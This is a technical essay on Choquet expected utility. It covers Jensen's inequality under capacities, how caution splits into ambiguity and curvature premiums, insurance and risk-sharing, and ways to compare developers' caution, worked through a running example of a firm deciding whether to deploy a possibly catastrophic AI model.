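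Asano (2004) gives this proof in *Portfolio Inertia under Ambiguity*, the working-paper version of a 2006 article. Marinacci and Montrucchio (2003) prove the inequality differently in *Introduction to the Mathematics of Ambiguity*, a chapter published in 2004. They show that for any single option X there is an ordinary probability that agrees with the capacity on every event of the form "X is at least t". An increasing u leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged, so the expectations of X and u(X) under that probability equal their Choquet integrals, and the ordinary Jensen's inequality applies. They state the result for convex functions, with the inequality reversed, but the argument also covers concave ones.

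In the urn bet that pays $120 on black, $60 on red and nothing on yellow, this probability assigns decision weights of 1/6 to black, 1/3 to red and 1/2 to yellow. A bettor whose utility is the square root of the prize has a certainty equivalent of about $19.43, below the Choquet mean of $40. If black and yellow swap payoffs, the inequality still holds, but the probability that reproduces the integrals puts 1/2 on black. Jensen's inequality can therefore hold for every bet even though no single probability fits the bettor's choices.

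Jensen's inequality survives the loss of additivity better than most standard integral inequalities. Mesiar, Li and Pap (2010), in *The Choquet Integral as Lebesgue Integral and Related Inequalities*, note that the Cauchy, Hölder and Minkowski inequalities all need extra conditions. Jensen's still requires u to be increasing, because a negative slope would reverse the ranking of payoffs and break the scaling step. Li and colleagues show that under uncertainty aversion the result also holds for decreasing utility. Mistakes are easy to make here, and *Jensen's inequality for Choquet integral revisited* corrects a version that had stood in the literature for ten years.

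### When the shape of utility cannot rescue a deployment

Asano wanted the inequality in order to explain why investors sometimes neither buy nor sell an asset. The same reasoning applies to deployment. With v(N) = 0.90, deploying has a Choquet mean of −1. By Jensen's inequality, its Choquet expected utility is at most u(119), below u(120). So every firm with this capacity and an increasing concave utility function, however slight the curvature, chooses not to deploy.

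The firm would also refuse the opposite bet, which loses 10 if the model is safe and gains 100 if there is a catastrophe. If v(C) = 0.02, the Choquet mean of that bet is 0.02 × 100 − 0.98 × 10 = −7.8. Asano proves the corresponding result for an investor, who neither buys nor sells when the price is between two Choquet means. The width of that range depends on the capacity, not the utility function. Under expected utility, the investor buys below a single price and sells above it.

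A positive Choquet mean, unlike a negative one, does not determine whether a firm with concave utility should deploy. When the firm used Dempster's rule on evaluators who were otherwise certain of safety, deployment had a Choquet mean of +5.4. The logarithmic firm's certainty equivalent was only about +0.1, and a firm with the more sharply curved utility −1/wealth would have a certainty equivalent of −14.5.

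### Optimists satisfy the inequality too

The inequality holds for every capacity, including optimistic ones. Suppose the logarithmic firm has v(N) = 0.99 and v(C) = 0.09, which add up to more than one. Its Choquet mean for deploying is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = +8.9, and its certainty equivalent is +7.6, which is lower, as the inequality requires. But if the reference probability of catastrophe is 0.05, the mean under that probability is only +4.5. The firm would turn down a sure 7 in order to deploy, so a firm can satisfy the inequality without being cautious about catastrophe.

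Jensen's inequality gives no information about a developer's attitude to ambiguity, because it compares the certainty equivalent with the Choquet mean, which already reflects any pessimism or optimism in the capacity. Marinacci and Montrucchio's proof rewrites the Choquet mean as an ordinary mean, but the probability it uses varies with the option, so that probability cannot serve as a fixed benchmark.

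Szeligowska and Kaluszka (2016), in *On Jensen's inequality for generalized Choquet integral*, use the same comparison to define risk aversion. An agent is risk averse if she would always pay at least as much to get rid of a risk as an agent with linear utility and the same capacity. If the firm with v(N) = 0.90 had already committed to deploying, it would pay 12.2 to get out of it with logarithmic utility and 1 with linear utility. The optimistic firm also counts as risk averse. It would give up its deployment for 7.6, whereas a firm with linear utility and the same optimism would require 8.9.

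With this definition, they recover the familiar result for standard CEU. As long as the capacity gives at least one event a value strictly between 0 and 1, an agent is risk averse exactly when her utility is concave. One such event is enough because the agent can face every possible pair of payoffs on it. Suppose v(B) = p, and a bet pays b if B happens and a smaller amount a if it doesn't. Risk aversion then requires

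(1 − p) × u(a) + p × u(b) ≤ u((1 − p) × a + p × b)

This is the definition of concavity for one fixed weight p. If it holds for all a and b, and u is increasing and continuous, it holds for every other weight too.

Risk aversion is equivalent to concave utility here because the definition compares the agent with someone who has linear utility and the same capacity, so the two can differ only in the shape of their utility. A more common definition compares a gamble at known odds with its ordinary mean. In Schmeidler's version of CEU, risk aversion in this sense is also equivalent to concave utility, because the theory reduces to expected utility when the odds are known. The model in *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (2025) reduces instead to rank-dependent utility, in which people reweight even known probabilities according to how good the outcomes are.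 The shape of utility is then only part of a person's attitude to known risks.

### Total ignorance

The exception in Szeligowska and Kaluszka's result is a capacity whose only values are 0 and 1. Total ignorance produces such a capacity: if the evaluators' triplet is [0, 0, 1], belief in catastrophe and belief in safety are both 0, and only the certain event has capacity 1. The Choquet integral then equals the worst payoff. An increasing u doesn't change which payoff is worst, so the two sides of Jensen's inequality are equal whatever the shape of u.

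In this case, the firm values deployment at −100 whether its utility function is logarithmic, linear, or even convex, so that it seeks risk when probabilities are known. With any of these functions, it would refuse any deployment that could leave it worse off, however much the deployment might earn. An extreme optimist with the same triplet would use plausibility, consider only the best payoff, and value deployment at +10.

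The curvature of utility can also have no effect on the deployment decision when ignorance is only partial. Evaluators with some evidence of danger and none of safety gave the combined triplet [0.32, 0, 0.68], so v(N) = 0 and v(C) = 0.32. Because v(C) is between 0 and 1, curvature still affects how the firm values an option that pays more in a catastrophe. But the value of deployment depends only on v(N), so the firm again values it at −100. Evidence of safety could change the firm's decision, but making the firm less risk averse would not.

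### Separate capacities for gains and losses

Szeligowska and Kaluszka prove their theorems for a more general integral, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced for cumulative prospect theory. That theory describes people who judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. One capacity, μ, weights the gains, and another, ν, weights the losses:

∫₀^∞ μ(X > t) dt − ∫₋∞^0 ν(X < t) dt

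Deployment is then worth 10 × μ(N) − 100 × ν(C). In the standard Choquet integral, ν is the conjugate of μ, so ν(C) must equal 1 − μ(N). Here the firm can set μ(N) and ν(C) independently.

A developer that is hopeful about gains and fearful about losses weights gains by the plausibility of safety and losses by the plausibility of catastrophe. With the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] from Yager's rule, these weights are μ(N) = 0.97 and ν(C) = 0.32. They add up to 1.29 because both include the 0.29 of ignorance.

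An option that loses 100 in a catastrophe and nothing otherwise is worth −32 to this developer. With a sure 100 added, the option pays nothing in a catastrophe and 100 otherwise. It should then be worth 68, but the developer values it at 97 because the possible loss, which ν weights, has become a possible gain, which μ weights.

| Capacities | μ(N) | ν(C) | Option that loses 100 in C | Same option plus a sure 100 | Increase |
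|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility for both | 0.97 | 0.32 | −32 | 97 | 129 |
| Belief for both | 0.68 | 0.03 | −3 | 68 | 71 |
| Standard CEU, pessimistic | 0.68 | 0.32 | −32 | 68 | 100 |

The proof of the Choquet inequality relied on translation, which now fails. Szeligowska and Kaluszka find that Jensen's inequality for this integral depends on whether

μ(A) + ν(not A) ≤ 1

for every event A. If this condition holds, the inequality is true for every increasing concave function f with f(0) ≥ 0. If it fails, so does the inequality for functions such as f(x) = x + 100, as in the first row of the table, where 97 is more than 68. In standard CEU, the sum is always exactly 1.

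Their paper also treats the condition as necessary for any particular f of this kind, and concludes that an agent with concave utility is risk averse only if the condition holds. This is too strong, because they set u(0) = 0 and the linear function u(x) = x satisfies the inequality with equality for every pair of capacities. Kałuszka and Szeligowska correct their own claim in a later article in Polish, *O modelu awersji do ryzyka Arrowa-Pratta dla uogólnionej całki Choqueta*, where they prove that the inequality holds for every pair of capacities when f is increasing and concave and f(0) = 0. The condition is needed only when f(0) is positive, and it reverses when f(0) is negative. An agent with concave utility and u(0) = 0 is therefore risk averse in their sense whatever her two capacities are.

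The converse, that a risk-averse agent must have concave utility, still needs capacities with values strictly between 0 and 1. Under total ignorance, the hopeful and fearful developer would have μ(N) = ν(C) = 1 and would value deployment at 10 − 100 = −90, the sum of the best gain and the worst loss. For capacities like these, Jensen's inequality requires only that f(a) + f(b) ≤ f(a + b) whenever a is a loss and b is a gain, and some non-concave functions also satisfy this condition.

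So the trouble with the sure 100 comes from moving the zero point, and it would arise even with linear utility. This matters for the hopeful and fearful developer, because its decision depends on where it puts zero. If it measures payoffs from its present position, deployment is worth

0.97 × 10 − 0.32 × 100 = −22.3

and it holds back. If it measures total wealth instead, it will have 130 or 20. Both are positive, so only μ counts, and deployment is worth

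20 + 0.97 × 110 = 126.7

which is more than the 120 it has now, so it deploys. Neither the evidence nor the utility function has changed.

Szeligowska and Kaluszka's application uses total wealth. They also show that if a loss can never exceed the agent's wealth, ν has no effect and only the shape of utility above zero matters. A developer that measures outcomes as total wealth therefore does not act on its fear of losses unless a catastrophe could bankrupt it. Its deployment decision depends on its choice of reference point as well as on its hope about gains and fear of losses, and it should expect critics to ask why it chose that reference point.

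Sure amounts can also matter for other reasons. *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026) allows the capacity to vary with the decision-maker's certainty equivalent, so a developer could become more or less pessimistic as it became better off.

### The condition in published data

Szeligowska and Kaluszka check their condition against three sets of weights from the literature on prospect theory. These weights apply to known probabilities. If g transforms the probability of a gain and h that of a loss, the condition becomes g(p) + h(1 − p) ≤ 1 for every p. Tversky and Kahneman's function, for instance, is

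p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The other two are a function by William Goldstein and Hillel Einhorn, with values that Mohammed Abdellaoui estimated, and one by Drazen Prelec, exp(−(−ln p)^0.74), for both gains and losses.

Szeligowska and Kaluszka plot the three pairs and report that all of them satisfy the condition. The graphs hide some small violations, which appear when one computes the sums directly:

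| Weights | 95% chance of gain, 5% of loss | 1% chance of gain, 99% of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 0.905 | 1.0004 |
| Goldstein and Einhorn | 0.902 | 0.983 |
| Prelec | 1.0001 | 1.013 |

Prelec's weights fail the condition for rare events, and Tversky and Kahneman's fail it narrowly for rare gains. Even Goldstein and Einhorn's would fail for a gain with a probability below about one in 180,000. But none of these sums is close to the hopeful and fearful developer's 1.29, and for a rare loss, the case that resembles deployment, two of the three sums are well under 1. Somebody with Tversky and Kahneman's weights and linear utility would value deployment at about −3.2 even if everyone agreed that the probability of catastrophe was 0.05.

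## Splitting caution into an ambiguity part and a utility part

Jensen's inequality starts from a firm's Choquet mean, so measuring how pessimistic or optimistic that mean is requires a benchmark from outside the firm's own capacity. Economists have proposed several benchmarks, and the same firm can count as ambiguity averse under one but not under another.

### Convexity and two alternatives

Schmeidler defined aversion to uncertainty as a taste for hedging. A person is averse to uncertainty if, whenever they like option f at least as much as g, they also like every mixture of f and g at least as much as g. The urn bettor who preferred a half-and-half mixture of the black and yellow bets to either bet alone was hedging in this sense. A person who follows CEU meets this definition exactly when their capacity is convex.

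Epstein (1999), in *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion*, has no quarrel with this in Schmeidler's own setting, where mixing two options means playing a lottery and an experimenter can watch people choose among the mixtures. Outside a laboratory, we mostly see people choosing among plain bets. For plain bets on the three-colour urn, Epstein shows that convexity is neither necessary nor sufficient for the choices Ellsberg reported. He uses two capacities:

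| Event | Non-convex capacity | Convex capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Red (30 of 90 balls) | 8/24 | 1/12 |
| Black, and likewise yellow | 7/24 | 1/6 |
| Red or black, and likewise red or yellow | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Black or yellow (60 of 90 balls) | 13/24 | 1/3 |

The non-convex capacity produces the usual choices, red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". It is not convex because the values it assigns to red and black add up to 15/24, while "red or black" gets only 12/24. A bettor with this capacity does not always prefer to hedge. A bet that pays one unit of utility on red is worth 0.33 and the same bet on black is worth 0.29, but combining half of each bet is worth only 0.25.

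A person with the convex capacity makes the opposite choices. They would rather bet on black, whose number is unknown, than on red, and on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". Most people would call this ambiguity seeking.

Epstein's own definition begins with a list of events whose odds are known, such as red and "not red" in the urn. His benchmark is a person who assigns a probability to every event and cares only about the resulting distribution of outcomes. This person may still treat known odds oddly, for instance by overweighting small probabilities. A firm is averse to uncertainty if there is some benchmark person such that, whenever that person prefers an option with known odds to some other option, the firm does too. Under CEU, it is enough to find a probability m and a continuous, increasing function g, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, such that

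v(A) ≤ g(m(A)) for every event A, with equality when the odds of A are known

The function g describes how the firm treats known odds, and any further shortfall in v counts as aversion to uncertainty. By this test, the non-convex capacity is averse to uncertainty, with m = 1/3 for each colour, but the convex one is not.

Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997), in *Ambiguity Made Precise*, use a narrower benchmark, an expected-utility maximizer with the same utility function as the firm. The firm is ambiguity averse if there is at least one such maximizer for whom the firm prefers a sure outcome to an uncertain option whenever the maximizer does. This definition requires no list of known odds, because only sure outcomes have to be free of ambiguity. They prove that for CEU it is equivalent to the capacity having a non-empty core, meaning that at least one probability measure assigns every event at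 least as much weight as the capacity does.

Equal chances for the three colours lie in the core of both of Epstein's capacities, so Ghirardato and Marinacci classify both bettors as ambiguity averse, including the one who seems to seek ambiguity. They defend this by noting that this bettor's capacities for red and "not red" add up to only 5/12, whereas they would add up to one for a bettor who took the 30 red balls as a known fact. They prove that an ambiguity-averse bettor who does take this as known cannot make the ambiguity-seeking choices.

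Neither alternative is fully satisfactory for a developer. Suppose everybody knows that P(C) is 0.05, but a firm gives catastrophe a weight of 0.10 only because it dislikes risk. The firm faces no ambiguity, yet Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition can still count it as ambiguity averse. They acknowledge this and suggest that some readers may prefer a name such as "chance aversion".

Epstein's definition can separate the two attitudes only if the firm also faces plenty of events with known odds, and the deployment example has none. The pessimistic firm that used Yager's rule has v(N) = 0.68 and v(C) = 0.03. A benchmark person who considers N and C equally likely could have g(1/2) = 0.68 and value every bet at least as highly as the firm does, which makes the firm averse to uncertainty. Another could have g(1/2) = 0.03 and value no bet more highly than the firm does, which makes the firm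 fond of uncertainty. The definition allows both benchmarks, so the firm counts as neutral. Ghirardato and Marinacci raise this objection with a two-colour urn and a bettor who values a bet on either colour at only 1/4.

With only the events N and C, Schmeidler's definition and Ghirardato and Marinacci's agree, since v(N) + v(C) ≤ 1 is the condition for both convexity and a non-empty core. They can disagree when there are more events, as in the example with two safeguards, where the lower envelope was not convex but its core contained both evaluators' probabilities. A firm that uses a lower envelope is therefore always ambiguity averse in Ghirardato and Marinacci's sense, even when it is not in Schmeidler's.

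### Why the core is the right test for the Choquet mean

For a reference probability P, every option has a Choquet mean no higher than its ordinary mean under P exactly when P is in the core.

The proof compares the Choquet integral with the ordinary mean layer by layer. The ordinary mean has the same form, with P(X ≥ t) in place of v(X ≥ t). If P(A) ≥ v(A) for every event A, each layer contributes at least as much to the ordinary mean as to the Choquet mean, so the ordinary mean is at least as high. Conversely, suppose the Choquet mean never exceeds the ordinary mean. A bet that pays 1 on event A and 0 otherwise has a Choquet mean of v(A) and an ordinary mean of P(A), so v(A) ≤ P(A) for every A, and P is in the core.

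For the pessimistic firm, the core contains every probability of catastrophe from 0.03 to 0.32. The reference probability of 0.05 is in that range, so the firm undervalues every bet on N or C relative to P, including bets that pay off in a catastrophe. An optimistic firm with the same evidence has v(N) = 0.97 and v(C) = 0.32. These values sum to more than 1, so no probability can give both events at least that much, and the core is empty.

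With more events, an empty core is harder to spot. Marinacci and Montrucchio present a test that Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley developed for cooperative games. The core is non-empty if and only if, for every collection of bets that together pay exactly 1 in every state, the Choquet means of the bets add up to at most 1. For example, a capacity with three states that gives 0 to each single state and 5/6 to each pair looks pessimistic, because the values of a single state and the complementary pair add up to only 5/6. But three bets that each pay one half on a different pair together pay 1 in every state, and their Choquet means add up to 3 × 5/12 = 1.25. The core is therefore empty, so whatever reference probability we choose, this capacity overvalues some option.

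### The two premiums

The gap between a firm's mean under P and its certainty equivalent is its total premium for uncertainty. The Choquet mean divides it into two parts:

total premium = (mean under P − Choquet mean) + (Choquet mean − certainty equivalent)

The first bracket is the ambiguity premium and the second is the curvature premium. Here they are for the logarithmic firm, with P(C) = 0.05 as the reference probability throughout:

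| Weight on catastrophe | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean under P | +4.5 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| Choquet mean | +4.5 | −25.2 | +6.7 |
| Certainty equivalent | −1.6 | −48.6 | +2.9 |
| Ambiguity premium | 0 | 29.7 | −2.2 |
| Curvature premium | 6.1 | 23.4 | 3.8 |
| Total premium | 6.1 | 53.1 | 1.6 |

The firm with a weight of 0.03 deploys, while the expected-utility firm with the same logarithmic utility and a probability of 0.05 does not. Jensen's inequality holds for both, so the curvature premium is positive in every column. The first firm's optimism appears only in its ambiguity premium, which is negative.

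An agent is risk averse in Szeligowska and Kaluszka's sense when her curvature premium is never negative. Ghirardato and Marinacci (2000), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Separation of Utility and Beliefs*, similarly hold a person's willingness to bet on each event fixed and call the remaining aversion "cardinal risk aversion", which corresponds to concave utility. If the firm with a weight of 0.32 had the more sharply curved utility −1/wealth, its curvature premium would rise from 23.4 to 47.7 and its ambiguity premium would stay at 29.7.

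Changing the capacity, by contrast, changes both premiums. In the table, the same logarithm produces curvature premiums of 6.1, 23.4 and 3.8 as the capacity changes, because a greater weight on catastrophe gives the steep part of the logarithm more influence. So 23.4 does not measure how much caution the firm's utility function would cause on its own.

The order of the subtraction matters for the same reason. We could instead start from the expected-utility firm, attribute its premium of 6.1 to utility, and attribute to ambiguity the 47.0 that the capacity adds. The total is still 53.1, but ambiguity now accounts for 88% of the firm's caution, compared with 56% when we go through the Choquet mean. The latter method keeps the ambiguity premium independent of the utility function, but it is still a convention.

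The ambiguity premium also depends on the reference probability P. If P assigned catastrophe a probability of 0.20, deployment would have a mean of −12 and the ambiguity premium would be 13.2 rather than 29.7. Every probability in the core is a legitimate benchmark in Ghirardato and Marinacci's theory, so the capacity does not determine which one to use. This leaves open whether a firm's choices could reveal the split.

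### What happens when the stakes shrink

Suppose the firm can deploy at a fraction k of full scale, so that it gains 10k or loses 100k. The mean under P and the Choquet mean are both proportional to k, so the ambiguity premium is exactly 29.7k. The curvature premium shrinks much faster as k falls, roughly with k squared.

The reason is that a smooth utility function looks almost straight over a short distance. In the 1960s Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt turned this into an approximation. Let w be the firm's present wealth, X the payoff at full scale and m its Choquet mean. The ranking of the outcomes does not depend on k, so the decision weights stay the same, and a second-order expansion of utility around w gives a weighted average of

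u(w) + u′(w) × km + ½ × u″(w) × k² × (weighted mean of X²)

The same expansion for a sure payoff of km − π, where π is the curvature premium, gives approximately

u(w) + u′(w) × (km − π) + ½ × u″(w) × k² × m²

Setting the two equal and solving for π gives

π ≈ ½ × r(w) × (weighted variance of X) × k², where r(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w)

The coefficient r(w) is the Arrow-Pratt measure of absolute risk aversion. For logarithmic utility it is 1/w, or 1/120 here. The variance under the decision weights is 0.68 × 0.32 × 110² ≈ 2,633, so the approximation is about 11.0 × k².

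| Scale k | Ambiguity premium | Curvature premium, exact | Curvature premium, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7 | 23.4 | 11.0 |
| 1/2 | 14.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 1/10 | 2.97 | 0.115 | 0.110 |
| 1/100 | 0.297 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |

The Arrow-Pratt approximation works well at a tenth of full scale but misses more than half of the premium at full scale. It uses the firm's risk aversion at a wealth of 120, but a catastrophe would leave the firm with 20, where its absolute risk aversion is six times as high. If the loss were 120 instead of 100, the firm would lose everything and its log utility would fall to minus infinity. The exact curvature premium would then be 88.4, while the approximation would give 15.3. The formula is therefore unsuitable for working out how a developer should treat a ruinous loss.

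At small scales, almost all the caution comes from ambiguity, because the ambiguity part shrinks in proportion to the stakes while the utility part shrinks with their square. Economists call these first-order and second-order effects. The difference explains why the logarithmic firm with an agreed probability of 0.05 accepts a deployment at half scale, while the firm with a weight of 0.32 refuses at every scale.

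*First-Order and Second-Order Ambiguity Aversion* generalizes this beyond any one model of choice. If ambiguity aversion is second-order, some exposure to an ambiguous option is optimal whenever there is a subjective belief under which its expected outcome is positive, but zero exposure can be optimal if the aversion is first-order. So a refusal to deploy even on a tiny scale follows from the way CEU models ambiguity aversion, not from ambiguity aversion itself. In the smooth model of Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, a popular rival to CEU, the ambiguity premium is second-order.

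### Do losses and gains differ?

Li and colleagues argue that under CEU the order of the effect depends on whether a person faces a gain or a loss. They define a "capacity premium" as what someone would pay to get rid of an uncertain amount kX. When X adds to wealth, the premium π satisfies

CEU of (w + kX) = u(w + k × Choquet mean of X − π)

When X reduces wealth, it satisfies

CEU of (w − kX) = u(w − k × Choquet mean of X − π)

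They find that the premium for a gain is second-order, while the premium for a loss is approximately

−(Choquet mean of X + Choquet mean of −X) × k

Let X be the loss from a catastrophe alone, in thousands, so that X is 100 in C and 0 in N, and use the pessimistic firm's capacity v. As a positive amount, X is highest in C, so its Choquet mean is 100 × v(C) = 3. Subtracted from wealth, X makes C the worst outcome, so the Choquet mean of −X is −100 × (1 − v(N)) = −32. The premium is therefore about 32 − 3 = 29k, which is the loss of 100k times the ignorance of 0.29.

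This first-order term is real, but it comes from the benchmark. The definition measures the premium from an anticipated loss of 3, which counts only the evidence for catastrophe. The firm also counts the ignorance, so it values the loss at −32 even without utility curvature. In a footnote, Li and colleagues replace the benchmark with the Choquet mean of −X, and the first-order effect disappears. At full scale, the logarithmic firm's premium is 49.4 under the main definition and 20.4 under the footnote's, a difference of exactly 29, or 32 − 3.

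The same change of benchmark can be applied to gains. A gain of 10 in N and nothing in C has a Choquet mean of 6.8, but a benchmark that also counted the ignorance in favour of N would be 9.7. Measured from that benchmark, the premium for a gain would have a first-order term of 2.9k, which is again the stake times the ignorance. So it does not follow that CEU makes people treat small losses differently from small gains.

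For the deployment as a whole, the corresponding gap between the pessimist's Choquet mean of −25.2 and the optimist's of +6.7 is 110 × 0.29 = 31.9. The mean under P is 4.5, so the pessimist's ambiguity premium is 4.5 − (−25.2) = 29.7 and the optimist's is 4.5 − 6.7 = −2.2. The gap is the difference between these two premiums.

Two errors in the paper could mislead someone who applies its formulas. First, the text describes the loss premium as negative for a person averse to uncertainty, but the formula makes it positive, as one would expect of an amount that such a person pays. The paper's proof of its Jensen inequality also relies on the positive sign. Second, the formula for the gain premium omits the factor of ½ that appears in the Arrow-Pratt approximation. The appendix correctly derives the premium's second derivative at k = 0, but a Taylor expansion multiplies that derivative by k²/2.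 At a tenth of full scale, the printed formula gives 0.22, nearly twice the exact 0.115. At full scale it gives 21.9, which happens to be close to the exact 23.4, so checking it on a large loss would not reveal the error.

### A Jensen inequality that optimists can fail

Li and colleagues' version of Jensen's inequality uses the same benchmark, and here the benchmark is useful. They ask when the inequality holds for every concave function of X, including functions that fall as X rises, such as the utility of wealth after a loss of X. They prove that it does exactly when

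Choquet mean of X + Choquet mean of −X ≤ 0

The optimistic firm has v(N) = 0.97 and v(C) = 0.32, and faces the same loss of 100 in C. Its Choquet mean of X is 32 and that of −X is −3, so the condition fails. With logarithmic utility, the firm values its uncertain wealth as highly as a sure 113.7, but the inequality allows at most 120 − 32 = 88. The pessimistic firm satisfies the inequality, with a value of 67.6 against a limit of 117. Unlike the version for increasing utility, which every capacity satisfies, this condition can be used to detect optimism.

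This condition is still a weak test of ambiguity aversion. It holds for every X if and only if v(A) + v(not A) ≤ 1 for every event A. The capacity that gives 5/6 to each pair of states satisfies this, although its core is empty, so for any probability P it values some option above that option's expected utility under P. Li and colleagues describe their result as disentangling risk aversion from uncertainty aversion. It does so with two events, but with three or more, a capacity can pass their test even when no fixed P makes the ambiguity premium non-negative for every option.

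### How much the firm would pay for insurance

Li and colleagues apply these results to insurance. Under expected utility, a risk-averse person buys full cover at an actuarially fair price and only partial cover, or none, at a higher one. Under CEU, they find that someone with concave utility buys full cover even when the insurer adds a loading λ to the fair price, as long as

λ ≤ −(Choquet mean of L + Choquet mean of −L) / (Choquet mean of L)

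where L is the loss. For the pessimistic firm and a loss of 100, this is 29/3, or 0.29/0.03. The firm would fully insure up to a loading of about 9.7 times the "fair" price, which means paying about 10.7 times that price in total.

The number is less surprising given how the paper defines "fair". Its fair price is the insured's own Choquet mean of L, 100 × v(C) = 3. No insurer calculated this price, and it leaves out the ignorance that makes the firm want cover. The firm would pay at most 3 × 10.7 = 32 for full cover, which is the loss times the firm's weight on catastrophe. If an insurer used P to set the fair price, it would be 5, and the maximum loading would be 5.4 times that price. If the firm had no positive evidence of catastrophe, so that v(C) = 0, the paper's fair price would be zero and the maximum loading infinite, but the firm would still pay up to 32.

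The definition also explains why Li and colleagues find that full insurance at a fair price may not be optimal for a risk-averse person who isn't averse to uncertainty. The optimistic firm gives catastrophe a weight of only 0.03, but the "fair" price would be 32, so it could reasonably decline the insurance.

The more robust finding is that the firm buys full cover at prices well above any estimate based on P. The maximum price is 32 for both the logarithmic and the linear firm, because an almost fully insured firm has almost no remaining risk, and the curvature premium on a small risk is second-order. By contrast, a logarithmic firm that simply believes P(C) = 0.05 stops buying full cover as soon as the price exceeds 5.

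Insurance could also change the deployment decision. Cover of 110 would leave the firm with 10 minus the price of the cover whether or not a catastrophe happened, so even the pessimistic firm would deploy if it could buy that cover for less than 10. If the price equalled the expected payout under P, the cover would cost 5.5 and the firm would earn a sure 4.5, its mean under P. The insurer would then bear all the ambiguity and might charge extra for it.

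### Spreading the risk over many people

A government might avoid these premiums by sharing a risky project among its citizens. Arrow and Robert Lind showed in 1970 that this works under expected utility if the project's returns are independent of people's other income. When n taxpayers each hold a share of 1/n, each one's risk premium is roughly proportional to 1/n², so the total is roughly proportional to 1/n and approaches zero as n grows.

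Li and colleagues find that the result survives under CEU if everybody gains when X rises, but not if everybody loses. Each loser's premium is first-order, so in the running example n losers have a total premium of about n × 29/n = 29, however many of them there are. In a mixed population, the total vanishes only if the losers become a negligible share. With 10,000 people, of whom 100 are losers, it would be about 0.29. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round and requires the winners to be few, which contradicts the proposition just before it.)

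This contrast between winners and losers depends on the benchmark, because the first-order term for losers does. The total would vanish for both groups with the premium from the footnote, and for neither with the ambiguity premium relative to P. Suppose a thousand investors, each with a wealth of 120, logarithmic utility and a weight of 0.32 on catastrophe, took equal shares of the deployment. Their curvature premiums would total about 0.01, compared with 23.4 for a single firm, but their ambiguity premiums would total 29.7. Together they would value the deployment at about −25.2 and turn it down, whereas a thousand investors who all believed P(C) = 0.05 would value it at nearly +4.5 and accept. Even the second result relies on Arrow and Lind's assumption of independence, which would fail if the catastrophe also damaged the investors' other income.

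## Comparing two developers, including those with convex or capped payoffs

A regulator or an insurer often wants to know which of two developers is more cautious. In expected utility the usual answer is the Arrow-Pratt index. Szeligowska and Kaluszka show that this answer survives in CEU, provided that both developers have the same capacity and it gives at least one event a value strictly between 0 and 1. Three statements about the developers are then equivalent:

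- The first one's curvature premium is at least as large as the second one's, for every option and every level of wealth.
- The first one's utility is an increasing concave function of the second one's.
- The first one's Arrow-Pratt index is at least as high at every level of wealth.

The proof again applies Jensen's inequality, here to the function g that turns the second developer's utility into the first one's. If g is concave, the inequality implies that the first developer's premium is at least as large as the second's. Conversely, if the first developer's premium is at least as large for every option, the inequality holds for every option, so g must be concave. Differentiating g twice then shows that it is concave exactly when the first developer's index is never below the second's.

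Square-root utility, for example, has an index of 1/(2w), half that of the logarithm. With a weight of 0.32 on catastrophe, its curvature premium for deployment is 10.4, compared with the logarithm's 23.4. The theorem is stated for two concave utility functions, but its proof does not depend on concavity, so the comparison also holds for developers with convex utility.

The theorem does, however, require both firms to share the same capacity. A logarithmic firm that puts a weight of 0.05 on catastrophe values deployment at −1.6. A linear firm with a weight of 0.32 values it at −25.2, although its Arrow-Pratt index is lower at every level of wealth. The theorem doesn't apply to two laboratories that read the same evaluations differently, because their capacities differ.

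### When the capacities differ

Under expected utility, two developers with different beliefs cannot be ranked by overall caution. If one laboratory gives catastrophe a probability of 0.20 and another gives it 0.05, the first will like small bets on safety less and small bets on catastrophe more, so neither is more cautious about everything. Wakker and Yang (2019), in *A powerful tool for analyzing concave/convex utility and weighting functions*, avoid this problem by testing whether one person likes to average out payoffs measured in the other person's utility units. Their test isolates the shape of utility whatever the two people believe, but they develop it only for expected utility.

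CEU allows laboratories to differ in more ways, because one can have a lower capacity than another for both N and C. *In search of a characterization of the preference for safety* (Cohen and Meilijson, 2011) compares two decision-makers, Ursula and Victor, who may differ in both utility and capacity. Victor prefers safety more than Ursula if he takes a sure amount over an uncertain option whenever she does.

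For options with two outcomes, the answer depends on two functions, one comparing Ursula's and Victor's capacities and the other their utilities. The first is the capacity transformation function f, where f(q) is the highest capacity that Victor gives to any event to which Ursula gives at most q. The second is the lower envelope function L. For any low and high amounts, there is a sure amount whose utility for Ursula is a fraction q of the way from the low amount's utility to the high amount's. For Victor, that fraction may be different, and L(q) is the lowest it can be for any pair of amounts.

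Ursula prefers the sure amount to a bet when her capacity for the winning event is no higher than the fraction at which she places that amount. The same goes for Victor. He therefore follows her in every two-outcome choice exactly when

f(q) ≤ L(q) for every q from 0 to 1

If Victor's utility is an increasing concave function of Ursula's, L(q) equals q, and he only needs a capacity that never exceeds hers. Otherwise L(q) is below q for every q between 0 and 1, and he needs extra pessimism to compensate.

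Extra pessimism can make one person prefer safety more than another whose utility is more concave. In one of Cohen and Meilijson's examples, Victor prefers safety more than Ursula for this reason. Ursula has square-root utility and gives each of three states a probability of 1/3. Victor has linear utility, but his capacity is only 1/9 for each single state and 4/9 for each pair. Both value a prize of 90 in one state at 10, and a prize of 90 in two states at 40. If the three states pay 0, 40 and 90, Ursula values the bet at 27.8 and Victor at 23.3.

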